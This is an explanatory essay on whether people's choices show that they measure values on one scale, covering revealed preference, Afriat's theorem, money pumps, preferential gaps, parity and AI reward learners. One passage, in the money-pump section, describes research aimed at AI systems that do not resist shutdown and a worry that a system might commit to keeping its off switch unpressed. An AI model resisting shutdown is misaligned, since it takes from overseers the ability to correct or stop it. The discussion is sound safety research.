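# Do actual choices show that people already measure their values on one scale?

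## The argument from actual choices and the terms it uses

Value commensurability is the question of whether people can measure the different things they care about, such as safety, income, friendship and liberty, on one common scale. Philosophers have mostly argued over it by thinking about those things themselves. Economists, and some people who work on AI, tend instead to look at what people choose when they cannot have everything, and infer that people must already be using such a scale.

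Suppose a builder has two job offers that differ only in pay and risk. One pays $1,000 a year more but carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a fatal accident, and she takes it. If ten thousand builders did the same, they would together earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them would die each year. On this argument, her price for bearing risk is at most $10 million per expected death, even if she insists that no sum could make up for a life. Economists call such a figure the value of a statistical life. It applies only to small risks, so it does not imply that she would accept certain death for $10 million.

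Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. People choose between bundles of different goods, such as more pay with less safety, or less pay with more safety.
2. When someone takes one bundle and could have had the other, the choice reveals a preference.
3. Enough preferences of this sort fix an exchange rate between the goods.
4. So people already commensurate their values, whatever they say about them.

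A single choice gives only a bound on the rate. If the builder also turns down an otherwise identical job that pays just $600 extra, her rate lies between $6 million and $10 million, and further offers can narrow the range. Public decisions can set similar bounds. A New York Review of Books review of Howard Steven Friedman's book *Ultimate Price* describes hypothetical road improvements in Ohio that would cut annual deaths from about 700 to about 500. If officials would pay $200 million for the improvements but not $800 million, their price for preventing a death lies between $1 million and $4 million, counting only one year's deaths.

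Narrowing the bounds in this way assumes that a single figure lies between them. If a builder has to answer yes or no to every offer, an observer can find a switching point in her answers even if she didn't have one beforehand.

The inference has a long history in public policy. Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014) traces one early form to military planning, where think-tank analysts laid out a range of options and generals picked among them. Because budgets were limited, the generals' choice would typically involve more deaths than the minimum possible with more money, so the range of options also put a price on the lives lost. Jack Carlson, a former Air Force pilot whose advisers included the economist Thomas Schelling, generalised the point in his 1963 dissertation, "The Value of Life Saving", where he observed that a whole range of policy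 choices put an implicit value on a life.

### What the terms mean

Goods are commensurable if one can measure them in units of a common scale. Two options are comparable if some positive relation holds between them: one is better or worse than the other, or they are equally good. Comparison does not need a unit. Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, calls this a platitude of economics and measurement theory. Her example is that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Similarly, a person can rank holiday destinations in order of preference without being able to say how much they prefer one to the next.

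Two options are unranked if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the standard example, taken from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

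An exchange rate is the amount of one good that exactly makes up for losing one unit of another. The builder's $10 million is an implied exchange rate (strictly, an upper bound on one), since an observer calculated it from her conduct and she may never have thought of it. A person's exchange rates can also change with circumstances. For example, someone may want more money to take on additional risk when they already bear a lot of it than when they bear little.

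Revealed preference, a method the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, infers what people prefer from what they choose when they have alternatives. The observer has to assume that the builder knew about the extra risk and could have taken the safer job. To combine several of her choices, the observer must also assume that her tastes didn't change between them. Even then, if she picks A when B is available, she may strictly prefer A or be indifferent between the two.

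Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The argument depends mainly on this condition, because it rules out unranked options. An observer who assumes completeness has already assumed that the lawyer's life ranks above the clarinettist's, below it, or exactly equal to it.

Writers on this subject use "incommensurable" in two senses. Chang reserves it for items that no common scale of units can measure precisely, and she traces that idea to the Pythagoreans, who found lengths in a regular pentagon whose ratio cannot be expressed in whole numbers. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein means much the same in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, where he claims that people do not assess human goods "along a single metric". Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia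 of Philosophy calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The difference matters for the argument from choices because someone might be able to rank every option without having a unit for the gaps between them. That person's options would be incommensurable in Chang's sense but not in Raz's. When options have no order, the plainer word "unranked" avoids the confusion.

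### Three ways to read the conclusion

That people "already commensurate their values" could be a claim about the pattern of their choices, about their minds, or about the values.

On the as-if reading, an observer can describe the choices as though one scale had produced them. AI courses teach a precise version of this. Bruda (2023), in lecture slides, presents the theorem of Frank Ramsey and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, there is a function U that assigns a real number to each outcome, such that U(A) is at least as great as U(B) exactly when the agent likes A at least as much as B. Bruda cautions that an agent can be entirely rational in this sense "without ever representing or manipulating utilities and probabilities", and gives the example of a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which pairs each board position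 with a move. The moves are those that an agent maximising its chances of winning would make, but the table contains no numbers for those chances. The as-if reading therefore depends on whether people's choices are consistent with one another, which an observer can check without asking how people reached them.

The psychological reading adds the claim that the chooser's mind compares the options on one scale. The builder would have to convert safety and money into a common quantity, perhaps unconsciously, and choose the option with the larger total. A consistent record of choices is weak evidence for this, as the tic-tac-toe table shows. Experiments on how people decide would be better evidence. They could show whether people trade one value for another at the same rate when an experimenter asks in a different way, and what people do when they can put off the choice or hand it to someone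 else.

A person could also weigh everything on one mental scale and be wrong to do so. The evaluative reading holds that the goods themselves, or the values someone would stand by after reflection, have a common measure. Choices are only indirect evidence about this, since people choose in haste, in ignorance and under pressure, and sometimes disown the choice later. The relevant evidence includes considered judgements about cases such as Raz's two careers, and arguments about whether a better-informed judge would still find the careers unranked.

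Much of the disagreement comes from people who establish one of these claims and assert another. A wage study can support the as-if reading for a group of workers. A conclusion about how any one worker thinks requires a further premise, and a conclusion about what her safety is worth requires yet another.

### Who makes the argument

One common form of the argument starts from scarcity. According to material from Gresham College, a London institution that gives public lectures, limited money forces us to trade one illness or death against another, and "we need to choose conversion rates, and a common currency", which may or may not be money. This is sound advice for a health budget, but officials who need to choose a rate may not have had one before. The need for a common currency is therefore poor evidence that people already measure their values on one scale.

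In *Value Judgments, Incommensurability, and Rationality* (2025), Alessio Sardo, a law professor in Genoa, complains more sharply that philosophers have lost touch with real decisions. Arguing from microeconomics, he says that Raz and Chang rely on personal intuitions to support a metaphysics of values that is "completely divorced from the way real individuals decide". He writes that people choosing between dinner at a restaurant and a film, or between two apartments, do not think about intrinsic values. They try to do as well as they can given their budget, the supply of what they want and the information they have. He adds that judges rarely have trouble putting a sum on damages, including moral damages. He explains regret as the ordinary awareness of opportunity cost, meaning what one gives up by choosing, whereas pluralists such as Bernard Williams took it as a sign of irreducibly different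 values.

This is the psychological reading, stated as a fact about how people think. Sardo's formal model, however, describes a perfectly rational actor. He writes the actor's utility function as U = ∑wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the amount of some good, uᵢ converts that amount into a score and wᵢ is the weight of the good in the total. Such an actor has exchange rates by construction. To make up for a small loss of good j, it needs wⱼuⱼ′ / wᵢuᵢ′ times as much of good i (the primes mark how fast each score rises as the amount grows). But Sardo lists completeness among the axioms of rational choice and says that "individuals in flesh and bones" regularly violate those axioms.

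Sardo can answer that the violations are mistakes. He suggests that people find two options incommensurable because they cannot work out the probabilities, do not know all the attributes of the options, or have never faced such a decision. On this view, people would rank the options if those problems were fixed. That may be true in many cases, but it is a hypothesis about what better-informed people would do, and the choices people actually make with those problems cannot confirm it by themselves.

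One of his examples also seems to show less than he wants. A woman who has set aside 100 euros for going out must take either her son to Disneyland Paris or her husband to a restaurant, and she feels torn between being a good mother and a kind partner. The conflict disappears if she moves another 100 euros into the same mental account, but only because she can then do both. She still doesn't know which outing was better, or at what rate she trades one for the other.

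His choice of targets is also a bit odd. He treats the lack of a common measure as implying that options are incomparable, but Chang rejects that step and holds that no options are incomparable. She thinks some pairs stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par", and Sardo replies that he cannot see how this differs from being equally good. That is a fair challenge, but it concerns the evaluative question, which a description of how people shop for apartments will not answer. Another legal scholar, Posner (1998), also criticised the incommensurability thesis in *Strategic Basis of Principled Behavior* and proposed a strategic basis for conduct that looks principled.

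The one-scale picture enters AI through the theory of rational agents. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has a chapter called "Making Simple Decisions", which covers the basis of utility theory, functions that score outcomes with several attributes, and agents whose preferences are unknown. Tradeoffs over life and death come up in ordinary teaching of this material. Slides for an AI course at Montana Tech define utilities as a mapping from states to real numbers. They list the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, among their scales and describe it as useful when people pay to reduce the risks of a product. In those units, the builder took on 100 micromorts for $1,000, or $10 each.

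Textbook treatments are often more careful than the slogan that everyone has a price. In *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth present the properties of preference as axioms for a rational agent and ask readers to consider whether each is reasonable. Anyone who accepts all the axioms should accept what follows from them, so readers who dislike the result should ask which axiom to give up. Those who believe that some options are unranked would most obviously give up completeness.

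### The reply in brief

Raz, Chang and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson all deny that choosing requires a common scale. Raz holds that when neither of two careers is better and there are good reasons for both, a person may reasonably take either. This fits the economist Amartya Sen's account of maximising, on which a choice is justified as long as no other option is better. Anderson argues that there is sometimes no good reason to compare the overall worth of two goods, as when someone has to work out what she owes her mother and what she owes a friend. Chang does think that justified choice depends on comparison, but she warns against inferring that options are comparable just because someone chose between them. In her example, a judge must award a piano prize but cannot compare the two finalists for musical talent. The judge can still decide by switching to another consideration, such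 as delightful phrasing, and the decision does not show that the pianists were comparable in talent. If any of these arguments is right, the second premise fails as it stands, because the builder might have taken the riskier job without preferring it to the safer one or being indifferent between them.

### What a reward learner has at stake

A reward learner is an AI system that uses human choices or other behaviour to estimate a function that gives each outcome a single number. Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the function is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of outcomes, before the system has seen any data. It can represent two outcomes as close in value, but not as unranked.

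If people do have a common scale, at least on reflection, estimating an exchange rate from their choices is harmless and even useful. Hesitation and inconsistency are then noise around a true rate, much as Sardo describes them, and more data should improve the estimate. If some options really are unranked, the same procedure will still return an exchange rate, but that rate will partly be a product of the format. A system that acts on its scores could then sacrifice one good for another at a rate that the people it learned from never set and might not endorse. For example, a system given the choices of people who became lawyers and people who became clarinettists will assign each career a number, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyers may be enough to reverse the order.

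## What consistent choices prove mathematically

An observer can test the as-if reading from someone's choices alone, but not the psychological or evaluative reading. Economists have an exact test for a buyer who spends a budget at known prices, and they know exactly what passing it proves.

### From purchases to a utility function

Samuelson's idea becomes precise once the options have prices. If a buyer pays for one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, economists call the first "revealed preferred" to the second, and strictly so if the second was cheaper. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) as the condition that no chain of these comparisons leads from a bundle back to itself if any comparison in the chain is strict.

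Suppose a charity spends $20 a day on meals and nights of shelter. On Monday a meal costs $1 and a night costs $2, and the charity buys 4 meals and 8 nights. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it buys 8 meals and 4 nights. Each bundle would have cost $16 on the other day, so each day the charity passed over the other day's choice even though it was cheaper. If more is always better, no scoring of bundles can explain both purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes indices that measure such inconsistency by how much money an adversary could in principle extract from it. These indices are positive exactly when GARP fails. Here, an adversary who bought each bundle on the day it cost $16 and sold it to the charity for $20 would make $8.

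Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is always better will satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing utility function under which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford. The function can also be concave, which means that a mixture of two bundles scores at least as high as the average of their scores.

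The proof builds the function from the data. Write xₜ for the bundle bought at purchase t and pₜ for the prices at the time. When GARP holds, one can find a score uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t, and λₜ converts those dollars into points. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases. Anything the buyer could have afforded at purchase t cost no more than xₜ, so its utility is at most uₜ. The inequalities ensure that xₜ itself has utility exactly uₜ, so no bundle the buyer could have afforded has higher utility.

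Many utility functions can fit the same purchases. Suppose the charity had instead bought 8 meals and 6 nights on Monday, then 6 meals and 8 nights on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost $22 on the other day, which was over budget, so GARP holds. If both λs are 1, the inequalities require only that the two scores differ by no more than 2 points. An observer can score Monday's bundle a point above Tuesday's, a point below it or level with it, and all three scorings fit both purchases. The purchases therefore don't show which bundle the charity prefers. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), one purchased bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if every fitting utility function ranks them that way (excluding functions under which a buyer can be fully satisfied).

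The scores are also only ordinal, meaning they rank the bundles but don't measure how much better one is than another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that if a function fits the choices, any increasing transformation of it fits too. Doubling or cubing every score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged, so a bundle having twice the score of another doesn't mean it is twice as good.

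These transformations preserve exchange rates at the margin, but those rates are less informative than they look. If the fitted function is smooth, its exchange rate at a purchased bundle must equal the ratio of the prices, since otherwise the buyer would have gained by buying a little more of one good and less of the other. So the charity's implied exchange rate for a night of shelter is two meals on Monday and half a meal on Tuesday. One unchanging utility function can produce both rates, each equal to that day's price ratio.

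### What the theorem leaves open

Afriat's theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but it gives no reason to think that the buyer used it or anything like it. For example, the charity's trustees might disagree about how meals compare with shelter, and so decide always to spend half the money on each. Their purchases will satisfy GARP at any prices, and the number of meals multiplied by the number of nights is a utility function that fits them exactly, even though the trustees never calculated it.

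Even the shape of the fitted function may reveal nothing about the buyer. The survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes that assuming a concave utility has the same empirical content as the seemingly much weaker assumption that there is always some slightly different bundle the buyer would prefer. Finding a concave function is therefore no evidence that the buyer's appetite for each good tapers off. Without some such assumption, no dataset could fail the test, because, as Dziewulski and colleagues observe, a constant function, which describes a buyer who is indifferent to everything, fits every possible dataset.

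Experiments with language models illustrate why a high consistency score in one setting is weak evidence of a stable scale that the chooser carries into the next. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored its answers on an index that equals 1 for consistent choices and falls the more the budgets must be shrunk to remove the contradictions. (The charity's first pair of purchases would score 0.8.) GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in every area, better than human subjects in comparable experiments, though the tests were not very demanding because they used only two goods and relatively few budgets. But in a 2025 study that Andrews also cites, giving a model a specialist role such as "economist" made it substantially less consistent. Researchers have since extended GARP tests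 to moral judgments, where the same caution applies.

The theorem also doesn't establish completeness. Dziewulski and colleagues define a preference relation as complete, so every candidate explanation they consider ranks all the options. The trustees might follow their halving rule because they have no ranking for many bundles, and their receipts would look the same. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, drop the assumption. They give each option an upper and a lower utility, so two options can be incomparable, and apply the model to data from Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. They use an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation unrelated to people's tastes, to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. Completeness can therefore be tested empirically, but a consistent record of choices isn't enough to test it.

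### The hospital administrator

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also derives an exchange rate, but he starts from waste. His essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) discusses a hospital administrator named Robert, who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. The case comes from an experiment in which most subjects were angry that Robert would even consider the question. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert doesn't value money in itself and wants only to save as many lives as possible, counting each equally. He argues that if Robert succeeds, his spending must fit some constant price per life.

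Suppose Robert funds a project that costs $600,000 per life saved and rejects one that costs $400,000. If he can shift money from the first to the second, he will save more lives on the same budget. Once no such shift is possible, every project he funds costs no more per life than any he rejects. His choices then fit any price per life between the cost of the most expensive project he funded and that of the cheapest one he rejected.

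Yudkowsky notes that the argument requires projects to be small relative to the budget. If one option saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, it costs just $2,000 per life, but Robert has to turn it down if he has only $100 million. The argument also doesn't show that Robert has a price per life in mind. He may refuse to think about prices and just rearrange his spending until he can't find a way to save more lives. In a footnote, Yudkowsky adds that nothing in the essay is what mathematicians would call a proof.

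To see what the price measures, suppose Robert can choose among four projects, each of which he must fund in full or not at all.

| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | 4 | $50,000 |
| B | $300,000 | 3 | $100,000 |
| C | $500,000 | 2 | $250,000 |
| D | $900,000 | 1 | $900,000 |

With $500,000, Robert does best by funding A and B, which save seven lives. He has paid $100,000 per life for B and declined to pay $250,000 per life for C, so his implied price for a life lies between those figures. With $1 million he adds C and saves nine lives, which raises his implied price to between $250,000 and $900,000. His values haven't changed, since he still counts each life as one and money as nothing. The price rose because he had already funded the cheaper ways to save lives.

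So the price measures scarcity. If L(B) is the largest number of lives that a budget of B dollars can save, and L is smooth, the price per life is 1 divided by the number of extra lives that one more dollar would save. The number of extra lives per dollar plays the same role as the λ in Afriat's inequalities, which the economist Hal Varian interpreted as the marginal utility of income, according to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019). Two administrators with identical values could therefore pay different prices per life, such as $800,000 at a rich hospital and $150,000 at a poor one, so the higher price wouldn't show that the rich hospital cared more about its patients.

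Yudkowsky says he has not shown that dollars have an intrinsic worth that trades off against lives. Robert also had a common scale before the argument began, because he was counting lives and treating them all alike. The case would be harder if he had two aims and no settled way of comparing them.

### Two groups of patients and a coin

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that Robert thinks saving one ten-year-old matters as much as saving five seventy-year-olds, so that his goal is no longer to maximize the total number of lives saved. Robert's choices are still wasteful by a weaker standard if he could have saved more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. Yudkowsky claims that Robert's choices either fit some consistent relative value for the two groups or fail this standard.

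In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. She valued an orange at 4 apples when buying and at 2 or 3 when selling.

Inconsistent rates can be wasteful, but someone who wastes nothing may still not have ranked the options. Suppose Robert's budget can save any combination of x children and y older patients for which x² + y² is at most 10,000. The best combinations lie on a curve, and he has narrowed his choice to two points on it: 60 children and 80 older patients, or 80 children and 60 older patients. He cannot rank the two plans, so he tosses a coin.

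The slope of the curve at any point is −x/y. If the coin picks the first plan, saving slightly more children would mean saving fewer older patients, at a rate of 0.75 per child, and an observer will report that Robert values a child at three-quarters of an older patient. If it picks the second, the reported rate is about 1.33, and he seems to favour children. In both cases the observer has correctly measured the slope of the curve of possible plans, but the rate doesn't reflect a ranking because Robert didn't make one.

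This result holds whenever the set of achievable combinations is convex, meaning that its outer edge has no dents. Every point on that edge then maximises some weighted sum of the two goals. Any choice from such a set that wastes nothing therefore implies an exchange rate, so the existence of Robert's rate shows only that he wasted nothing.

If the set does have dents, there may be no constant exchange rate. Suppose Robert must choose one of three indivisible programmes, which save 10 children, 10 older patients, or 4 of each, and he chooses the third. His choice wastes nothing, since neither of the others does at least as well for both groups. But whatever weights an observer gives the two groups, one of the other programmes gets a higher total. A utility function can still explain his choice, for example by multiplying the two numbers, but it won't have a constant exchange rate. Yudkowsky's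 requirement that options be small rules this case out, because Robert could then split the money between the first two programmes and save 5 of each.

Yudkowsky's argument is still partly right when the choice repeats. Suppose Robert faces the same curve every month, only the totals matter, and he tosses the coin again each time. If he gets one head and one tail, he saves 140 children and 140 older patients over two months. He could have saved about 141 of each by choosing the midpoint of the curve both times. Using different rates in different months saves fewer people in both groups than he could have saved with a single rate.

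But Robert can avoid this loss without ranking anything. If he tosses the coin once and sticks with the first plan, he saves 120 children and 160 older patients over the two months, and no other policy would save more in one group without saving fewer in the other. To avoid waste, he has to use the same rate throughout, but he doesn't need to have had a rate beforehand or to think that the one he adopted is better than the alternatives.

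### The dispute over money pumps

Some AI theorists make the more ambitious claim that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy if no utility function describes its behaviour. Such an agent can end up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. The usual demonstration is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent back where it started but poorer. Yudkowsky's example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. That person will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom.

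Circular preferences are hard to defend. Unranked options are different, because the person has no preference between them in either direction. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that AI safety writers have overlooked this. They often cite theorems that supposedly prove agents must maximise expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies, but he finds that none of the theorems proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness as one of its four axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

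Always having to choose something doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, either. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither could be indifferent or have what he calls a preferential gap. As with Raz's two careers, a small improvement can distinguish indifference from a gap. If adding a dollar to the egg still leaves the person with no preference, they have a gap.

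Thornley traces the following money pump against preferential gaps to Chang. The agent has the egg and may swap it for the album. It may then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Since it has no preference between swapping and not swapping in either case, it might make both swaps, and it would then have paid a dollar for an egg it already owned.

Thornley replies that nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to accept both trades. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg, it will keep the album. This policy never requires it to act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. If every result of continuing were worse than something available now, it would foresee this and stop. He adds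 that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms depend on completeness, so they cannot be used to support completeness.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Thornley was using an oddly narrow definition of "coherence theorem". He offered his own short theorem, that if no one can money-pump an agent, its preferences don't go in circles. But Shah acknowledged that his setup assumes completeness, because his agent can name a price for switching between any two worlds. He and Thornley largely agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had just left an assumption unstated.

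In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, John Wentworth held that the money pump still worked and that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. He withdrew his earlier view that an agent could safely refuse to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. Petersen (2023) answered with a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each point, the agent considers the plans still acceptable to it and picks any that was not already worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to choices under uncertainty.

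These replies show that unranked options don't inevitably lead to waste, but they have drawbacks. By the second trade, the egg is gone, and the agent has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It keeps the album only because of an offer that is no longer open, which a critic could fairly call honouring a sunk cost. Two agents with the same preferences and the same options may therefore have to choose differently because of their histories. The agent also needs foresight. If it doesn't know that further choices are coming, it can end up worse off than it might have been, although Petersen notes that this can also happen to agents with complete preferences.

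A commenter on Petersen's post raised a different worry, that the agent somehow picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. This matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design systems that don't resist being shut down, and a system that commits itself to keeping its off switch unpressed would not serve that purpose. Petersen answers that the initial pick was still arbitrary. He likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but an observer who saw only its last few steps toward the water might wrongly infer that it prefers water to hay.

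### What unranked options cost under risk

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives a more recent argument that needs no sequence of trades. In its example, an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and a slightly better version of the artist's life is still unranked against the banker's. The choice is between two gambles, and in each a fair coin decides which lives two people, here called Ann and Ben, will have.

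| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben an artist |
| Gamble 2 | Both have the better artist's life | Both are bankers |

Gamble 2 looks better for both Ann and Ben. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of being a banker or an artist, but the artist's life is better in Gamble 2, and the same is true for Ben. If something is better for everyone affected, it seems better overall. But each outcome of Gamble 2 is unranked against each outcome of Gamble 1. According to a principle the three call Negative Dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. By that principle, Gamble 2 is not better. Given some modest background assumptions, anyone who accepts both principles has to deny that the two lives were unranked.

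Tarsney and colleagues think that a defender of unranked options would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. Suppose someone's values allow a range of exchange rates between the two lives and favour none of them, and that they judge outcomes by adding up the value of the lives. Gamble 2 then has the higher expected total at every permissible rate, because it includes the improvement to the artist's life. But no outcome of one gamble is better than an outcome of the other at every permissible rate.

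Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds a related conflict for preferences. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance is incompatible with the standard independence axiom, on which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of the two a person prefers. This problem is more serious than the money pump because no policy about past offers can remove it. It gives people a reason to want complete preferences, but it is not evidence that they already have them.

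## How a person can choose without ranking the options

When someone becomes a lawyer when she could have become a clarinettist, an observer who relies on revealed preference will conclude that she ranks the legal career at least as high as the musical one. Joseph Raz replies that she may have had good reasons for both careers, found neither better, and picked one. He needs to show that some options are unranked and that a person can still sensibly choose between them.

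### The small-improvement test

Raz's two careers illustrate the best-known argument for unranked options, in which a slight improvement to one career doesn't make it better than the other. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) applies this argument to careers in corporate law and philosophy, neither of which seems better, even if the law firm raises its pay by $1,000.

In general form, the argument needs three judgements about two options, A and B, and an improved version of A called A+:

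1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If all three are true, A and B cannot be equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. The second judgement is hard to reject when A+ is just A with more money. The dispute is over whether anyone can be confident of the first and third.

The legal scholar Donald Regan argued against Raz in 1989 that, of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, even if nobody can tell which is the case. Careers are complicated, so someone who can't tell which of two is better may just be ignorant. Ignorance would also explain why the extra $1,000 doesn't help. If your estimate of how much more one career is worth to you could be off by $50,000 a year, a $1,000 raise will leave you about as unsure as before, even if it changes which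 career is better.

Chang replies with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You have all the relevant information, and you are the authority on how things taste to you. When the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before you tasted the tea, she replaced the drinks with a blue dress and a red one that you can see at the same time.

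A sceptic could accept this for drinks and dresses but still insist that careers can always be ranked. Chang therefore describes a hiring committee comparing two philosophers. The committee has read everything they have written, collected opinions from around the world and argued at length, and it concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who calls it a mistake should explain why careful people make it so often. That demand is fair, but it doesn't refute Regan, since very different things are hard to compare and careful people might well get them wrong.

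Even if it is correct, Regan's view would give little support to the argument from choices. If the lawyer didn't know how the two careers ranked, the hidden ranking can't have led her to choose law, and her choice is poor evidence of what that ranking was.

Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. A legal career would be better than a given philosophical one if its salary were high enough, and worse if its salary were low enough. Suppose that one dollar can never change the legal career from worse than the philosophical one to better. Then as the salary rises, there must be some level at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be exactly equal at that level either, because then 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar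 apart. Chang acknowledges that this looks like the old paradox in which one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, so a man with a full head of hair is bald. But in a numerical model, the premise about the dollar can be true without any paradox.

### A range of permissible rates

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, suppose that people compare options by several criteria and that a range of exchange rates between the criteria is permissible. Each rate produces its own complete ranking. One option is better than another only if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the rankings disagree about two options, those options are unranked.

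Imagine a planner who has to choose between preserving wetland and carrying out road projects that save lives. Given her values, she could equate one life with anything from 5 to 20 hectares of wetland, and she has no reason to prefer one rate in that range to another.

| Lives saved | Worth in hectares | Compared with 100 hectares of wetland |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 to 80 | Worse at every permissible rate |
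| 10 | 50 to 200 | Unranked |
| 11 | 55 to 220 | Unranked |
| 21 | 105 to 420 | Better at every permissible rate |

Ten lives rank above 100 hectares of wetland at some permissible rates and below it at others. An eleventh life is a clear improvement, but eleven lives are still unranked against the wetland, so the planner's options follow the same pattern as Raz's careers. They also satisfy a version of Chang's premise about the dollar, because one extra life can never turn a worse option into a better one. It takes at least 17 extra lives to cross the range in which the options are unranked.

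Suppose the planner chooses the ten lives. An observer who assumes that her preferences are complete will infer that she values a life at 10 hectares or more. On the range model, the observer can infer only that the top of her range is at least 10. If she had kept the wetland instead, with the same values, the observer who assumes completeness would have inferred a rate of at most 10, but on the range model it would follow only that the bottom of her range is at most 10.

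Her choices can look contradictory. Suppose that on Monday she saves ten lives instead of 100 hectares of wetland, and on Tuesday she saves another 100 hectares instead of eleven lives. Her values permitted each decision, but no single rate of exchange between lives and wetland fits both. Together the decisions are wasteful, because reversing both would have saved one more life and the same amount of wetland. Like the hospital administrator with his coin, she can avoid such losses by sticking to one rate.

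For Hájek and Rabinowicz, a preference is permissible if it would not be a mistake to have it. Several different preferences can be permissible, and a person may hold just one of them. One planner may have settled on 12 hectares of wetland per life and another on 7, without either being wrong. Their choices would reveal exchange rates that they really have, even though lives and wetland have no common measure, so the psychological reading would be true of both planners and the evaluative reading false. A third planner may not have settled on a rate. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that someone with gaps in her preferences might be undecided between several complete rankings.

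Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow that unranked options can be closer to having an order when more of the permissible rankings agree. If all rates between 5 and 20 hectares per life count equally, ten lives beat 100 hectares at 67% of them, eleven lives at 73% and nineteen lives at 98%. Nineteen lives would be "almost better" than the wetland, and Hájek and Rabinowicz think that people easily mistake this for better. However, the percentages depend on the unit used. The same range is 0.05 to 0.2 lives per hectare, and if all rates in that range count equally, ten lives win at only 33% of them. Hájek and Rabinowicz work out the weights from judgements about which options are better, and they warn against reading much into the exact figures. So the range of permissible rates alone does not predict how often the planner would choose the lives.

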